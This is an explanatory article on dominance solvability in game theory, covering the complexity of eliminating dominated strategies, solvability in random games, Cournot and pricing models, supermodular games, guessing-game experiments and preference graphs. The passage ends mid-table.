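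When a dominating mixture can use at most two strategies, the order of elimination can matter. An even mixture of rows 1 and 2 dominates row 3, and a mixture with 0.4 on row 3 and 0.6 on row 4 dominates row 5. If row 3 is removed first, only a mixture of three rows can dominate row 5, so row 5 stays. When mixtures can use up to three strategies, Conitzer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether any order removes a given strategy is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time in every case. Such an algorithm for one NP-complete problem would provide one for all of them.

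### Why weak dominance is harder

A linear program also detects weak dominance, and anyone can keep deleting weakly dominated strategies until none remains. That takes polynomial time, but the result depends on the order. The hard problem is to find out what some other order would have done. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that two questions about a given game are NP-complete:

- Is there some order of deletions that removes a particular strategy?
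- Is there some order of deletions that leaves each player with exactly one strategy?

Both remain NP-complete even with only two players and payoffs of 0 or 1. In such games, any strategy that a mixed strategy weakly dominates is also weakly dominated by a pure strategy, so the results hold for dominance by pure strategies and by mixed strategies.

The proof turns a logical formula into a game in which the order of deletion encodes a choice of truth values. Each variable has two rows, one for "true" and one for "false", and a column of its own. All the variables share one more column, W. The "true" row can be deleted only after the variable's column has been deleted and while W remains, and the "false" row only after W has been deleted and while the variable's column remains. One of the two columns must be deleted first, so at most one of the two rows can ever be deleted.

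Each condition in the formula has its own column, which can be deleted only after the deletion of a row that makes the condition true. The target row can be deleted only after all of those columns. So some order of deletions removes the target row exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies the whole formula. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

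In *The Complexity of Eliminating Dominated Strategies*, Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel (1993) had already found that strict dominance is computationally simple and that the weaker notions are complicated. Their hardness result for the second question covered only dominance by pure strategies, and its proof used nine different payoff values.

Fixing the order of deletion removes this difficulty. Pauly notes that deleting all weakly dominated strategies in each round gives a single result in polynomial time. The difficulty also disappears in two-player zero-sum games, where a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether some order removes a given strategy.

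### Games too large to write as a table

A test that runs in polynomial time in the size of the payoff table can still be impractical when the table is enormous. In a Bayesian game, each player first learns a private type, such as how much they value an item at auction, and a strategy specifies an action for every type. With 3 actions and 20 types, a player has 3²⁰ strategies, or about 3.5 billion. Conitzer and Sandholm found that, contrary to the usual order of difficulty, dominance by a pure strategy is harder to test in these games than dominance by a mixed one. Deciding whether a pure strategy dominates a given strategy is NP-complete, while a single linear program of manageable size decides whether a mixed strategy does. The linear program can set probabilities separately for each type, whereas a pure strategy has to use one action per type.

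Games with turns and hidden information, such as poker, have the same problem. Ganzfried (2025), in *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*, removes individual actions from the game tree instead of whole strategies from a table. Repeated removal takes polynomial time in two-player games where players remember everything they have learned, provided that each action is removed at a point that play can reach and where the acting player makes their last decision. Removing actions can shorten the tree and so create more such points.

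### How often a random game is solvable

Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021) study how common dominance-solvable games are when payoffs are random, in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*. If every payoff is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and every ranking of a player's strategies is equally likely against each opposing choice. Their main results concern dominance by pure strategies, which depends only on these rankings, so the shape of the distribution does not matter.

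The probability for a game with two rows and *n* columns can be derived by ranking the columns from best to worst for the column player when the row player chooses T. The first column cannot be dominated. The *k*th survives the first round only if it has a higher payoff against B than every column before it. This happens with probability 1/*k*, regardless of which earlier columns survived.

The game is then solvable exactly when one row beats the other against every surviving column. For T to do so, each column must either be deleted or favour T. The *k*th column fails this requirement with probability 1/(2*k*), because it survives with probability 1/*k* and then favours B half the time. B has the same chance as T, so the probability that the game is solvable is

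2 × (1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/6) × … × (1 − 1/(2*n*)).

This equals Alon and colleagues' formula, (2*n* − 1)!! / (2ⁿ⁻¹ · *n*!), where (2*n* − 1)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2*n* − 1. For large *n* the probability is about 1.13/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of columns roughly halves it.

| Columns in a game with two rows | Probability of being solvable | Average number of columns left after one round |
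|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 49.2% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 35.2% | 2.9 |
| 20 | 25.1% | 3.6 |
| 50 | 15.9% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 11.3% | 5.2 |

Solvability becomes rare much faster when both players have many strategies. The probability is 75% for a 2×2 game and 7/16, or about 44%, for a 3×3 game. Alon and colleagues find that it is below 5% from 7×7 onwards. In larger square games, elimination usually cannot begin. In a 10×10 game, a given row dominates another given row with probability 1/1024, and there are 90 ordered pairs of rows and 90 of columns, so the chance that any strategy is dominated is below 18%. Pure equilibria do not become rare in the same way, because each profile of an *m*×*n* game is an equilibrium with probability 1/(*mn*), so a random game has one pure equilibrium on average, whatever its size.

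Extra players also make solvability less likely. With three players and two strategies each, a dominant strategy must beat the other against four opposing profiles instead of two, and the probability of solvability falls from 75% to 121/512, or about 24%.

### Rounds and lopsided games

Large solvable games tend to need many rounds of elimination. A game with two rows never needs more than three rounds, which remove some columns, then a row, then the remaining inferior columns. About nine in ten solvable two-row games with 100 columns need all three. Alon and colleagues report that solvable 10×10 games need more than seven rounds on average.

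Elimination can still be useful when it doesn't solve the game. Alon and colleagues find that it removes a sizable fraction of strategies when one player has many more than the other. In a game with two rows and *n* columns, only about ln *n* (the natural logarithm of *n*) columns survive on average. Elimination removes fewer columns as the number of rows grows, because a dominating column has to be better in every row. Of 100 columns, the first round leaves about 5 on average if there are two rows, 14 if there are three and 44 if there are five. With ten rows it leaves at least 90. Later rounds can remove more.

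### What changes with mixtures or structured payoffs

Allowing mixed strategies to dominate can only make more games solvable, but the increase depends on how the payoffs are distributed. If payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that a 2×3 game is solvable rises from 62.5% to 31/48, or about 64.6%. The extra cases are those in which no column dominates another but a mixture of two columns dominates the third.

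A very skewed payoff distribution can make a much larger difference. Suppose that payoffs are positive and that the largest of many draws is almost always more than twice the second largest. In a game with two rows, T and B, and many columns, an even mixture of the best column against T and the best column against B then dominates nearly every other column. Usually only those two columns remain, and half the time the same row is better against both. The probability of solvability therefore approaches 1/2 instead of zero.

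The assumption that payoffs are independent matters even more for games that arise in practice. A 2×2 game is dominance solvable with probability 3/4 if payoffs are independent, but 2/3 if one player's gain is the other's loss or if both players always receive the same payoff. If each player's payoff is instead the sum of one part that depends only on their own strategy and another that depends only on the opponent's, every game without ties is solvable in one round, however large it is. Neighbouring prices or quantities also usually give similar payoffs, which independent draws do not reproduce.

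A low probability of solvability in random 10×10 games is therefore a poor guide to how often ten-strategy games in economics or politics are solvable. The same applies to games that researchers choose for experiments, some of which Alon and colleagues reanalyse. The low probability is better evidence that when a large game is solvable, chance is unlikely to be the reason. Moulin's voting procedures, for example, are solvable because of their rules, and someone who designs a procedure can look for rules that make it solvable.

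## Which well-known games are dominance-solvable, and do people find the solution?

The prisoner's dilemma is probably the most famous dominance-solvable game, and elimination solves it in one round. Two suspects each choose whether to stay silent or inform on the other. Sgroi's *Dominant Strategies* uses a version in which each serves two years if both stay silent and four if both inform. If only one informs, the informer serves one year and the other five. Informing shortens a suspect's sentence by a year whatever the other does, so both inform, although both would prefer mutual silence. Sgroi then adds a penalty that the criminal community imposes on informers. If the penalty is worse than an extra year in prison, silence strictly dominates informing and both stay silent.

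Many standard games in economics take more rounds of elimination, and whether it solves them can depend on details such as the number of firms or the smallest unit of money.

### Two firms choosing quantities

In the game that Cournot described in 1838, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Suppose two firms produce *q*₁ and *q*₂ at no cost, and the price is *a* − *q*₁ − *q*₂. Firm 1's profit is *q*₁(*a* − *q*₁ − *q*₂). For any given *q*₂, this rises until *q*₁ reaches the best response, (*a* − *q*₂)/2, and then falls.

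The best response is never above *a*/2, because the other firm cannot produce less than nothing. Profit is therefore already falling beyond *a*/2, whatever the other firm does, so *a*/2 strictly dominates every larger output. Once both firms' outputs are at most *a*/2, the best response is at least *a*/4, and *a*/4 strictly dominates every smaller output. With *a* = 120, the rounds go as follows:

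| Elimination round | Surviving outputs | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 0 to 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 to 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 to 45 | 15 |
| 4 | 37.5 to 45 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 37.5 to 41.25 | 3.75 |

Each round halves the interval, which shrinks toward *a*/3, or 40. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application* proves the same result for firms with a constant cost per unit.

In the calculation, the price falls below zero when total output exceeds *a*. Sgroi instead stops the price at zero, which creates ties. If the other firm produces 60, outputs of 60 and 70 both earn nothing, so the first round relies on weak dominance. Any positive production cost breaks these ties, because a firm then loses more by producing more.

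No finite number of rounds reaches 40 exactly, because outputs can be any number. If firms can produce only whole units, the game is finite, but elimination does not solve it. After seven rounds, outputs of 39, 40 and 41 remain, and none can be eliminated because 39 ties with 40 as a best response to 41, and 41 ties with 40 as a best response to 39. If *a* is 120.5 instead, these ties disappear and seven rounds leave only 40.

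### Three firms

With three firms, the first round again removes every output above *a*/2, but the second removes nothing. Two rivals can now produce as much as *a* between them, and a firm's best response to that total is 0. Every output from 0 to *a*/2 is a best response to some total between 0 and *a*, so no pure or mixed strategy dominates it.

The game still has a single Nash equilibrium, in which each firm produces *a*/4, but elimination rules out only outputs above what a monopolist would produce.

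### When firms simply react

Two Cournot firms can also reach the solution without reasoning about each other if, in each period, both choose the best response to the other's previous output, a process called best-response adjustment. With *a* = 120, a firm facing an output of 40 + *d* responds with 40 − *d*/2, so the distance from the solution halves in every period. With three firms that all produce 30 + *d*, each responds with 30 − *d*, then with 30 + *d* again, so their outputs never converge.

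Moulin (1984) showed in *Dominance solvability and cournot stability* that, for a class of games, dominance solvability implies that best-response adjustment converges to the solution from any starting point. As Borgers and Janssen (1995) state the conditions in *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Games*, each player chooses from a closed interval of numbers, and payoffs are continuous and strictly quasi-concave in the player's own choice, which here means that they rise to a single peak and then fall. Moulin used weak dominance, but Borgers and Janssen note that the proof also works for strict dominance.

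The proof uses the same reasoning as the Cournot table. A player's largest best response strictly dominates every higher choice, because the payoff falls above it, and the smallest best response strictly dominates every lower choice. Each elimination round therefore leaves exactly the best responses to the previous round's intervals. Best-response adjustment also takes best responses, but to a single profile, so after *k* periods the players' choices lie in the set that survives *k* rounds. If those sets shrink to a point, the choices converge to it.

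In the Cournot games that Borgers and Janssen study, the converse also holds. A firm's best response falls when its rivals produce more. If elimination stops at an interval, firms that all start at its lower end jump to its upper end in the next period, then back again. *A fixed point characterization of the dominancesolvability of lattice games* (2007) gives a general test for games in which higher choices by others lead a player to choose lower. Such a game is dominance-solvable if and only if exactly one profile returns to itself when the players apply their best responses twice. With three Cournot firms, any common output between 0 and *a*/2 returns to itself after two steps, so the game is not dominance-solvable.

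In other games, adjustment can converge even though elimination does not solve the game. Suppose that three players each choose a number between −1 and 1, and each loses the square of the distance between their number and a target:

- player 1's target is 0.55(*x*₂ + *x*₃);
- player 2's target is 0.55(*x*₃ − *x*₁);
- player 3's target is −0.55(*x*₁ + *x*₂).

Best-response adjustment brings the profile at least 4% closer to (0, 0, 0) in every period. But a player's target can be anywhere between −1.1 and 1.1, depending on what the other two choose, so every number a player can choose is a best response to some pair of choices and none can be eliminated. Adjustment converges because the players' influences on each other partly cancel out, whereas elimination has to allow for every combination of the others' choices, including those in which the influences add up.

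*The relationship between stability and uniqueness* (Hefti, 2014) gives Moulin's local test, which makes this difference precise. The test uses a matrix of how strongly each player's best response reacts to each other player near the equilibrium, ignoring minus signs. If the largest eigenvalue is below 1, elimination solves the game within a small enough neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and if it is above 1, elimination does not. Local convergence of best-response adjustment depends on the same matrix with the minus signs kept. In the example with three targets, the largest eigenvalue is 1.1 without the signs, but with them no eigenvalue is larger than about 0.95 in absolute value. For *n* Cournot firms with no costs, the largest eigenvalue without the signs is (*n* − 1)/2, which is 1/2 for two firms, exactly 1 for three and more than 1 for four or more.

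### Larger markets

Adding firms does not always make a Cournot game unsolvable. Borgers and Janssen let the number of buyers grow along with the number of firms. Suppose that with *N* firms the price is *a* minus total output divided by *N*, and that producing *q* costs a firm *q*²/(2*s*). A firm that took the price *p* as given would supply *sp*, so a larger *s* means that supply reacts more strongly to price. If all its rivals raise output by one unit, a firm lowers its own by

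(*N* − 1)*s* / (*N* + 2*s*).

Elimination solves the game exactly when this quantity is below 1. If *s* is at most 1, the game is solvable with any number of firms. If *s* is 2, it is solvable only with five or fewer.

In the cobweb process, producers expect last period's price to continue and choose their supply accordingly. Borgers and Janssen prove more generally that, apart from borderline cases, sufficiently large markets are dominance-solvable if and only if this process converges to the competitive equilibrium from every starting point. In the linear example, the process converges when *s* is below 1, because supply then reacts less to price than demand does.

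### Games in which higher choices encourage each other

For the large class of supermodular games, counting the equilibria is enough to tell whether a game is dominance-solvable, which is less laborious than checking it round by round. A game is supermodular if a higher choice by one player makes higher choices more attractive to the others. When each strategy is a single number, this means that the advantage of any of a player's strategies over a lower one never shrinks when another player chooses higher. If payoffs are smooth, the derivative of a player's payoff with respect to their own choice must not fall as anyone else's choice rises. Strategies can also be lists of numbers, in which case raising one number on a player's list must also not make raising the others less attractive.

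Milgrom and Roberts (1990, Theorem 5) show in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* that the surviving set of a supermodular game has a largest and a smallest profile, both of which are pure Nash equilibria. Their examples include price competition, arms races, bank runs and the adoption of new technology.

For a finite game with one number per strategy, the proof starts from the profile in which everyone chooses their lowest strategy. Let *b* be a player's smallest best response to that profile. Every strategy below *b* does strictly worse than *b* there, and if the others choose higher, the advantage of *b* can only stay the same or grow. So *b* strictly dominates every strategy below it. After these deletions, each player has a new lowest strategy and the argument repeats. The process must stop, and it can do so only when each player's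 lowest remaining strategy is a best response to the others' lowest remaining strategies. That profile is an equilibrium. The same argument from the top gives another equilibrium, and everything that survives lies between the two. (With infinitely many strategies, the process may need infinitely many rounds, and Milgrom and Roberts assume enough continuity for the limits to be equilibria.)

If the game has only one pure equilibrium, the largest and smallest surviving profiles are both that equilibrium, so no other profile survives and the game is dominance-solvable. The proof uses only dominance by pure strategies, so the game is also purely dominance-solvable. In a symmetric game, having only one symmetric pure equilibrium is enough, because the largest and smallest equilibria are symmetric.

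The three-firm Cournot game has one equilibrium but is not dominance-solvable. It is also not supermodular, because higher output by one firm makes high output less attractive to the others. The two-firm game becomes supermodular if we rank firm 2's outputs in reverse, so that producing less counts as choosing higher. It is then dominance-solvable, because any supermodular game with a single equilibrium is. Reversing rankings can't make the three-firm game supermodular, because at least two firms must have their outputs ranked in the same direction.

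Elimination may remove nothing in a supermodular game with several equilibria. In a simplified version of a model that Milgrom and Roberts discuss, two traders search for each other, and each chooses an effort between 0 and 1. A trader who chooses *x* while the other chooses *y* gets *kxy* − *x*², so the best response is *ky*/2, up to the maximum of 1. If *k* is 1, the best response is half the other trader's effort. Each round of elimination then halves the highest surviving effort, and the solution is that neither trader searches. If *k* is 3, it is also an equilibrium for both traders to choose the maximum effort. Elimination then removes nothing, because every effort from 0 to 1 is a best response to some effort by the other trader.

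### Firms choosing prices

Milgrom and Roberts apply the theorem to firms that set prices for similar but not identical products. Suppose two firms have no costs, each can charge between 0 and 6, and firm 1 sells 12 − 2*p*₁ + *p*₂ units. Firm 2's formula is the same with the two prices swapped. The best response to a price *p* is (12 + *p*)/4, which rises with the other firm's price, so the game is supermodular. The first round of elimination leaves prices from 3 to 4.5, and the second leaves 3.75 to 4.125. Each round reduces the interval to a quarter of its width, and the solution is for both firms to charge 4.

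The equilibrium is unique because each firm reacts only weakly to the other. If there were two equilibria, the price that differed more between them would differ by only a quarter as much as the other price, which is possible only if both differences are zero. Milgrom and Roberts use a general version of this argument for any number of firms and several standard models of demand.

For some of these demand functions, profit is not supermodular but its logarithm is. Taking logarithms preserves the order of positive profits, so it doesn't change which strategies are dominated by pure strategies, the only kind of dominance the theorem requires. A game can therefore be dominance-solvable because a rescaled version of it is supermodular.

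The analysis changes when products are identical, because every customer buys from the cheaper firm. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, two firms have no costs and face total demand of 1 − *p*, which they share equally if their prices are the same. If they can charge any price from zero upwards, elimination removes nothing, even though the only equilibrium is for both to charge zero. Every price is a best response to a rival who charges zero, because every price then earns nothing.

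If prices must instead be whole cents and at least one cent, the game becomes dominance-solvable. The monopoly price, 50 cents, earns more than a price of 51 cents if the rival charges more than either, but both earn nothing if the rival charges 10 cents, so 50 cents only weakly dominates 51. A mixed strategy that usually charges 50 cents and very occasionally charges one cent does strictly better than 51 cents in both cases, because a price of one cent always sells something. The first round of elimination removes every price above 50 cents in this way, and each later round removes the highest remaining price. After 50 rounds, only one cent is left. If only pure strategies could dominate, elimination would stop with every price up to 97 cents remaining.

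### The guessing game

Experimenters have most often studied iterated reasoning with a game that has even simpler rules. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and a fixed prize goes to whoever is closest to a given fraction, such as two-thirds, of the average. Players who tie share the prize.

The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and guessing higher is never better than guessing 66.7. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target cannot exceed 44.4. The next limits are 29.6, 19.8 and 13.2, and after ten rounds of elimination the limit is about 1.7. The limits approach 0, and everyone guessing 0 is the only equilibrium.

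This argument uses weak dominance. Suppose there are three players, and two of them guess 20 and 50. If the third also guesses 20, the average is 30 and the target is 20, so the two players who guessed 20 share the prize. Any other guess by the third player loses, because the target moves only two-ninths as far as the guess, which leaves the player who guessed 20 closer. Guesses of 60 and 90 therefore both earn nothing, so neither is strictly better.

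Mixed strategies cannot help here as they did with prices in cents. If one opponent guesses some number *y* and the other guesses 2.5*y*, only a guess of exactly *y* wins anything. A mixed strategy can give positive probability to only a countable set of numbers, so it always earns nothing against some of these pairs. Strict elimination therefore removes no guesses in the standard game, where any number from 0 to 100 is allowed. If only whole numbers are allowed, a mixed strategy can strictly dominate the highest remaining guess in each round. With five or more players and a fraction of two-thirds, this process leaves 0 and 1 after 99 rounds. It stops there because everyone guessing 1 is also an equilibrium in the whole-number game.

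Moulin's voting procedures depend on weak dominance for a similar reason. In one of them, kingmaker, one voter appoints another to choose the outcome. A potential king should plan to choose their own favourite outcome, but this plan only weakly dominates the others because it makes no difference if someone else is appointed. The kingmaker can then appoint the voter whose favourite outcome the kingmaker likes best.

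### What people choose at first

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, showed that people do not usually guess 0 the first time they play, and later experiments on limited reasoning built on this result. The usual interpretation is that people reason through only a few steps. Someone who expects an average of 50 guesses 33, someone who expects others to guess 33 guesses 22, and the next step gives 15.

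But a player who guesses 22 may be able to reason further than two steps. Someone who understands the whole elimination argument but doubts that others do should guess well above 0. If the average turns out to be 36, for example, the target is 24, and a player who guesses 0 will probably lose to one who guesses 22.

The range of allowed numbers also seems to influence people's guesses. Benhabib, Duffy and Nagel (2019), in *(De)-Anchoring Beliefs in Beauty Contest Games*, removed the limits on guesses. Without an upper limit the average can be anything, so elimination cannot start. They also gave players private but correlated signals that could help them coordinate. Even without elimination, choices were closer to equilibrium than in the standard game. This suggests that the standard game's bounds, perhaps by making 50 an obvious starting point, account for part of the distance between first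 guesses and equilibrium. The signals may also have helped, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the bounds.

Games with small payoff tables avoid some of these difficulties. Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play 200 two-player games with random payoffs and three strategies per player. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* reanalyses their data by how many rounds of elimination the row player needs to identify the equilibrium strategy. Row players often choose that strategy when one or two rounds are enough, but significantly less often when they need three or more. They also choose it less often in games that are not dominance-solvable but have a single equilibrium, which is pure.

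This pattern is consistent with people being able to eliminate strategies for only two rounds, but people who never eliminate anything could produce it too. Sgroi works through this game:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 3 | 5, 1 | 6, 2 |
| **M** | 2, 1 | 8, 4 | 3, 6 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 9, 6 | 2, 8 |

R strictly dominates C for the column player. With C gone, U strictly dominates M and D for the row player, and L then beats R. The row player needs two rounds of elimination to find U, and the column player needs three to find L.

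Suppose both players treat the other's three strategies as equally likely. U gives the row player an average of 5, compared with 4.3 for M and 4.7 for D, so the row player chooses U. L gives the column player an average of 1.3, compared with 3.7 for C and 5.3 for R, so the column player chooses R. The row player, who needs two rounds of elimination to find the right answer, gets it without eliminating anything, while the column player, who needs three, gets the wrong one. This rule always gives the right answer when a player needs only one round, because a strategy that strictly dominates all the others also has the highest average. High rates of equilibrium play in easy games are therefore weak evidence that people reason by elimination.

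The difficulty of longer chains matters in practice because economists also design games to be solved by elimination. Abreu and Matsushima showed in 1992 that dominance-solvable games can approximately achieve a wide range of social goals. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* reports that Katok, Sefton and Yavas later found that laboratory participants could complete too few rounds for such mechanisms to work as intended. When critics raised this kind of concern, Abreu and Matsushima had replied that "agents can simply be educated about how the mechanism is solved". That would help with the reasoning, but each participant would also need to be confident that the others had understood. Mechanisms that rely on dominance by mixed strategies may be harder still, since experiments suggest that people find this kind of dominance much more difficult to recognise.

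### What changes with repetition

A player who fails to work through the elimination rounds may still learn the solution from experience. Suppose the two players in Sgroi's game meet repeatedly. In period 1 they treat all strategies as equally likely and choose U and R, as before. From then on they follow fictitious play. In period 2 the column player, having seen U, switches to L, the best response to U. The row player, having seen R, stays with U, the best response to R. Both then keep these strategies forever, having reached the solution after one observation instead of three rounds of reasoning.

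Play in the guessing game also moves towards the equilibrium when people repeat it. First guesses are usually far from 0, but later ones come closer as players see how low the target has been. Players in Nagel's experiment therefore failed to reach the equilibrium at the first attempt, but they did learn. How quickly guesses should fall depends on how players use their experience, so a slow decline can come from the learning rule itself. Suppose that the first average is 36 and that everyone then aims at two-thirds of the previous period's average. The next averages are 24, 16 and 10.7, and by period 11 the average is about 0.6. If everyone instead aims at two-thirds of the average of all past guesses, which is closer to fictitious play, the guess in period 11 is still about 12.

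Milgrom and Roberts prove that in supermodular games a wide class of adaptive learning rules, including fictitious play, leads to the same bounds as elimination. They also point out that most real situations have only imperfect precedents, so people probably combine reasoning with observation.

Repetition can also lead people away from the solution when they keep meeting the same opponents. In the two-firm Cournot game with *a* = 120, each firm earns 1,600 if both produce 40, but 1,800 if both produce 30, an output that elimination removes in the fourth round. In repeated Cournot experiments, people sometimes move towards such lower outputs because they match each other's quantities. A player who increases output soon finds that the rival has done the same and that the increase was unprofitable. These players have correctly learned how their opponents respond, but they no longer treat each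 period as a separate game.

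## What can a preference graph show about dominance solvability?

A preference graph records which payoffs are larger but not by how much, which is enough to test for dominance by pure strategies. Its nodes are the game's strategy profiles. An arrow joins two profiles that differ in only one player's strategy and points to the one that player prefers. If the player is indifferent, arrows run in both directions. Profiles that differ in both players' strategies have no arrow between them, because neither player can move from one to the other alone.

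### Drawing the graph

The game from the first section, with rows T and B and columns L, C and R, has six profiles. If the row player chooses T, the column player gets 0 from L, 1 from R and 2 from C, so arrows run from L to R, from R to C and from L to C. The whole graph has nine arrows:

| Fixed choice | Arrows |
|---|---|
| Row player chooses T | L → R, R → C, L → C |
| Row player chooses B | R → C, C → L, R → L |
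| Column player chooses L | B → T |
| Column player chooses C | B → T |
| Column player chooses R | T → B |

A sink is a node with no outgoing arrows. The only one here is (T, C), the solution. Every sink is a pure Nash equilibrium, because if a player could gain by moving, the node would have an outgoing arrow. When ties are drawn as two-way arrows, a sink is an equilibrium in which any player who deviates alone does worse. Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, draws an arrow only for a strict improvement, so the sinks are exactly the pure equilibria. The two conventions agree in strict games, where no player is indifferent between two of their own strategies when the others' choices are fixed.

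One strategy dominates another if every arrow between them points to it. The arrow between R and C points to C in both rows, so C dominates R. Deleting R removes its two nodes and their five arrows. Both remaining arrows between the rows point from B to T, so T now dominates B. Deleting B leaves one arrow, from (T, L) to (T, C).

The preference graph of a strict game has one arrow for each comparison in a full pass of pure elimination, so the graph of a game with *m* rows and *n* columns has *mn*(*m* + *n* − 2)/2 arrows.

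Many games share the same preference graph. Doubling one player's payoffs changes no arrows, and neither does taking the logarithm of positive profits, the step that made some models of price competition supermodular. Not every pattern of arrows is possible, because the arrows within each row must rank the columns, and those within each column must rank the rows, so neither can form a cycle. A strict 2×3 game has six possible rankings for each row and two for each column, so only 6² × 2³ = 288 of the 512 ways to orient its nine arrows are possible.

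### The four strict 2×2 graphs

A 2×2 game has four arrows, two for each player, and each can point either way. Apart from the names of the players and strategies, the 16 patterns come in only four kinds:

| Graph | Who has a dominant strategy | Sinks | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double dominance | Both players | 1 | 4 |
| Single dominance | One player | 1 | 8 |
| Matching Pennies | Neither | 0 | 2 |
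| Coordination | Neither | 2 | 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma has the double dominance graph. With single dominance, one player has a dominant strategy and the other's best choice depends on what the first does, so elimination takes two rounds. In Matching Pennies, the four arrows form a cycle because at every profile one player would rather switch. In Coordination, the arrows lead from two opposite corners of the table to the other two. An example is two people who only want to arrive at the same place. Reversing both of one player's arrows turns the Matching Pennies graph into the Coordination graph, and vice versa.

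Twelve of the 16 patterns are dominance-solvable, which matches the 75% found earlier for random 2×2 games. Allowing dominance by mixed strategies doesn't increase this number, because a player with two strategies has only one alternative to each.

### Solving a game from its 2×2 pieces

A subgame consists of some of each player's strategies, with the same payoffs. If every 2×2 subgame of a two-player game is dominance-solvable, so is the whole game. A strict game meets this condition exactly when no 2×2 subgame is Matching Pennies or Coordination.

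The proof starts from a strict game in which each player has at least two strategies and no pure strategy dominates another. It then shows that the game contains one of those two graphs.

1. Take any row *h*. Let F be the column player's favourite column against *h*, and W the least favourite.
2. F does not dominate W, so there is some row *k* against which the column player prefers W to F.
3. Consider the subgame with rows *h* and *k* and columns F and W. The column player's two arrows point in opposite directions. If the subgame is neither Matching Pennies nor Coordination, the row player's two arrows must point in the same direction. Suppose that they point to *h*.
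4. Take any other column X. Against *h*, X ranks between F and W. Against *k*, W ranks above F, so X either ranks above F or falls below W. The column player's preference between X and one of these two columns is therefore reversed when the row changes from *h* to *k*. The argument in step 3 applies to that pair of columns, so the row player also prefers *h* to *k* against X.
5. The row player therefore prefers *h* to *k* against every column, which contradicts the assumption that no strategy is dominated. If the arrows in step 3 point to *k* instead, *k* dominates *h*, with the same contradiction.

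A strict game with no Matching Pennies or Coordination subgame always has a dominated strategy, unless it has only one profile. Deleting strategies cannot create new subgames, so the same holds after every deletion, and elimination continues until one profile is left. The argument also works with ties if every 2×2 subgame is dominance-solvable, because elimination can only start in such a subgame if one strategy strictly dominates another.

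Every subgame in the proof includes row *h*, which could have been any row, so the proof gives a stronger result. If elimination by pure strategies does not solve a strict two-player game, every surviving strategy belongs to a Matching Pennies or Coordination subgame made up of surviving strategies. One such subgame somewhere in the table would not be enough for unrelated strategies to survive.

Shapley (1964), in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, had proved the zero-sum case. Each cell of a zero-sum game can be written as one number, the amount that the column player pays the row player. A pure equilibrium is then a saddlepoint, a number that is lowest in its row and highest in its column. Shapley showed that if every 2×2 subgame has a saddlepoint, so does the whole game. He also showed that some row or column is then "detached", a stronger property than being dominated. A row is detached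 if its largest entry is no larger than the smallest entry of some other row, even when the two entries are in different columns.

To find a detached row or column, Shapley solved the game twice, the second time with the payment going to the player who chooses columns. Let *v* be the value of the original game and *w* the value of the altered one. Some column has no entry above *v*, and some column has no entry below *w*. If *v* is smaller than *w*, these are different columns, and the column player in the original game should never choose the one with the higher entries. If *v* is larger than *w*, the same reasoning gives a detached row, and equal values need a separate argument. Repeatedly deleting rows and columns in this way solves a strict game. In 2023, Biggar and Shames proved the general version, which doesn't assume the game is zero-sum.

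### How much the 2×2 condition misses

A game can be solvable without meeting this condition, as the 2×3 game at the start of this section demonstrates. If we leave out C, its arrows form a cycle:

(T, L) → (T, R) → (B, R) → (B, L) → (T, L).

This is Matching Pennies. The game is solvable only because C dominates R, which breaks the cycle. If C were unavailable, the only equilibrium would be mixed.

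A strict two-player game meets the 2×2 condition exactly when it remains solvable whichever strategies are removed. Of the 288 strict 2×3 graphs, 180 are purely dominance-solvable, but only 132 have no Matching Pennies or Coordination subgame and so meet the condition. Checking the condition doesn't save work, since a 10×10 game has 45 × 45 = 2,025 subgames of size 2×2, while direct elimination needs at most 1,710 comparisons and updates. The theorem is more useful for explaining why a whole class of games is solvable than for testing a particular game.

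It also fails with three players. Suppose three people sit in a circle and each chooses 0 or 1. Each prefers 0, except when the person on their left chooses 0 and the person on their right chooses 1. If we fix any one person's choice, the other two face a solvable 2×2 game. For example, if the fixed choice is 0, the person whose right-hand neighbour is fixed always prefers 0, so the remaining person does too. But when all three are free to choose, each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, so no strategy is dominated. Milchtaich gives a game with the same properties, in which every subgame has exactly one pure equilibrium but elimination cannot begin.

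### Graphs shared by zero-sum and potential games

The 2×2 theorem implies that if a strict two-player graph belongs both to some zero-sum game and to some potential game, every game with that graph is dominance-solvable. This is surprising because zero-sum games and potential games otherwise look like opposites. In a potential game, a single function of the profile, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. A simple example is a game in which all players always receive the same payoff as one another.

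The reason is that potential games exclude the Matching Pennies graph and zero-sum games exclude the Coordination graph. Every arrow in a potential game raises the potential, so the arrows cannot form a cycle as they do in Matching Pennies. To see why a zero-sum game excludes Coordination, let the row player's payoffs be *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, and suppose that the sinks are the cells with *a* and *d*. The row player's arrows require *a* > *c* and *d* > *b*. The column player prefers lower numbers, so the other two arrows require *b* > *a* and *c* > *d*. Then *a* > *c* > *d* > *b* > *a*, which is impossible. A graph shared by both families therefore has neither kind of subgame, and the theorem applies.

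The zero-sum game and the potential game can have quite different payoffs. Here the row player's payoffs in a zero-sum game stand beside the payoffs that both players receive in a game of common interest:

| | Zero-sum: L | Zero-sum: R | Common interest: L | Common interest: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
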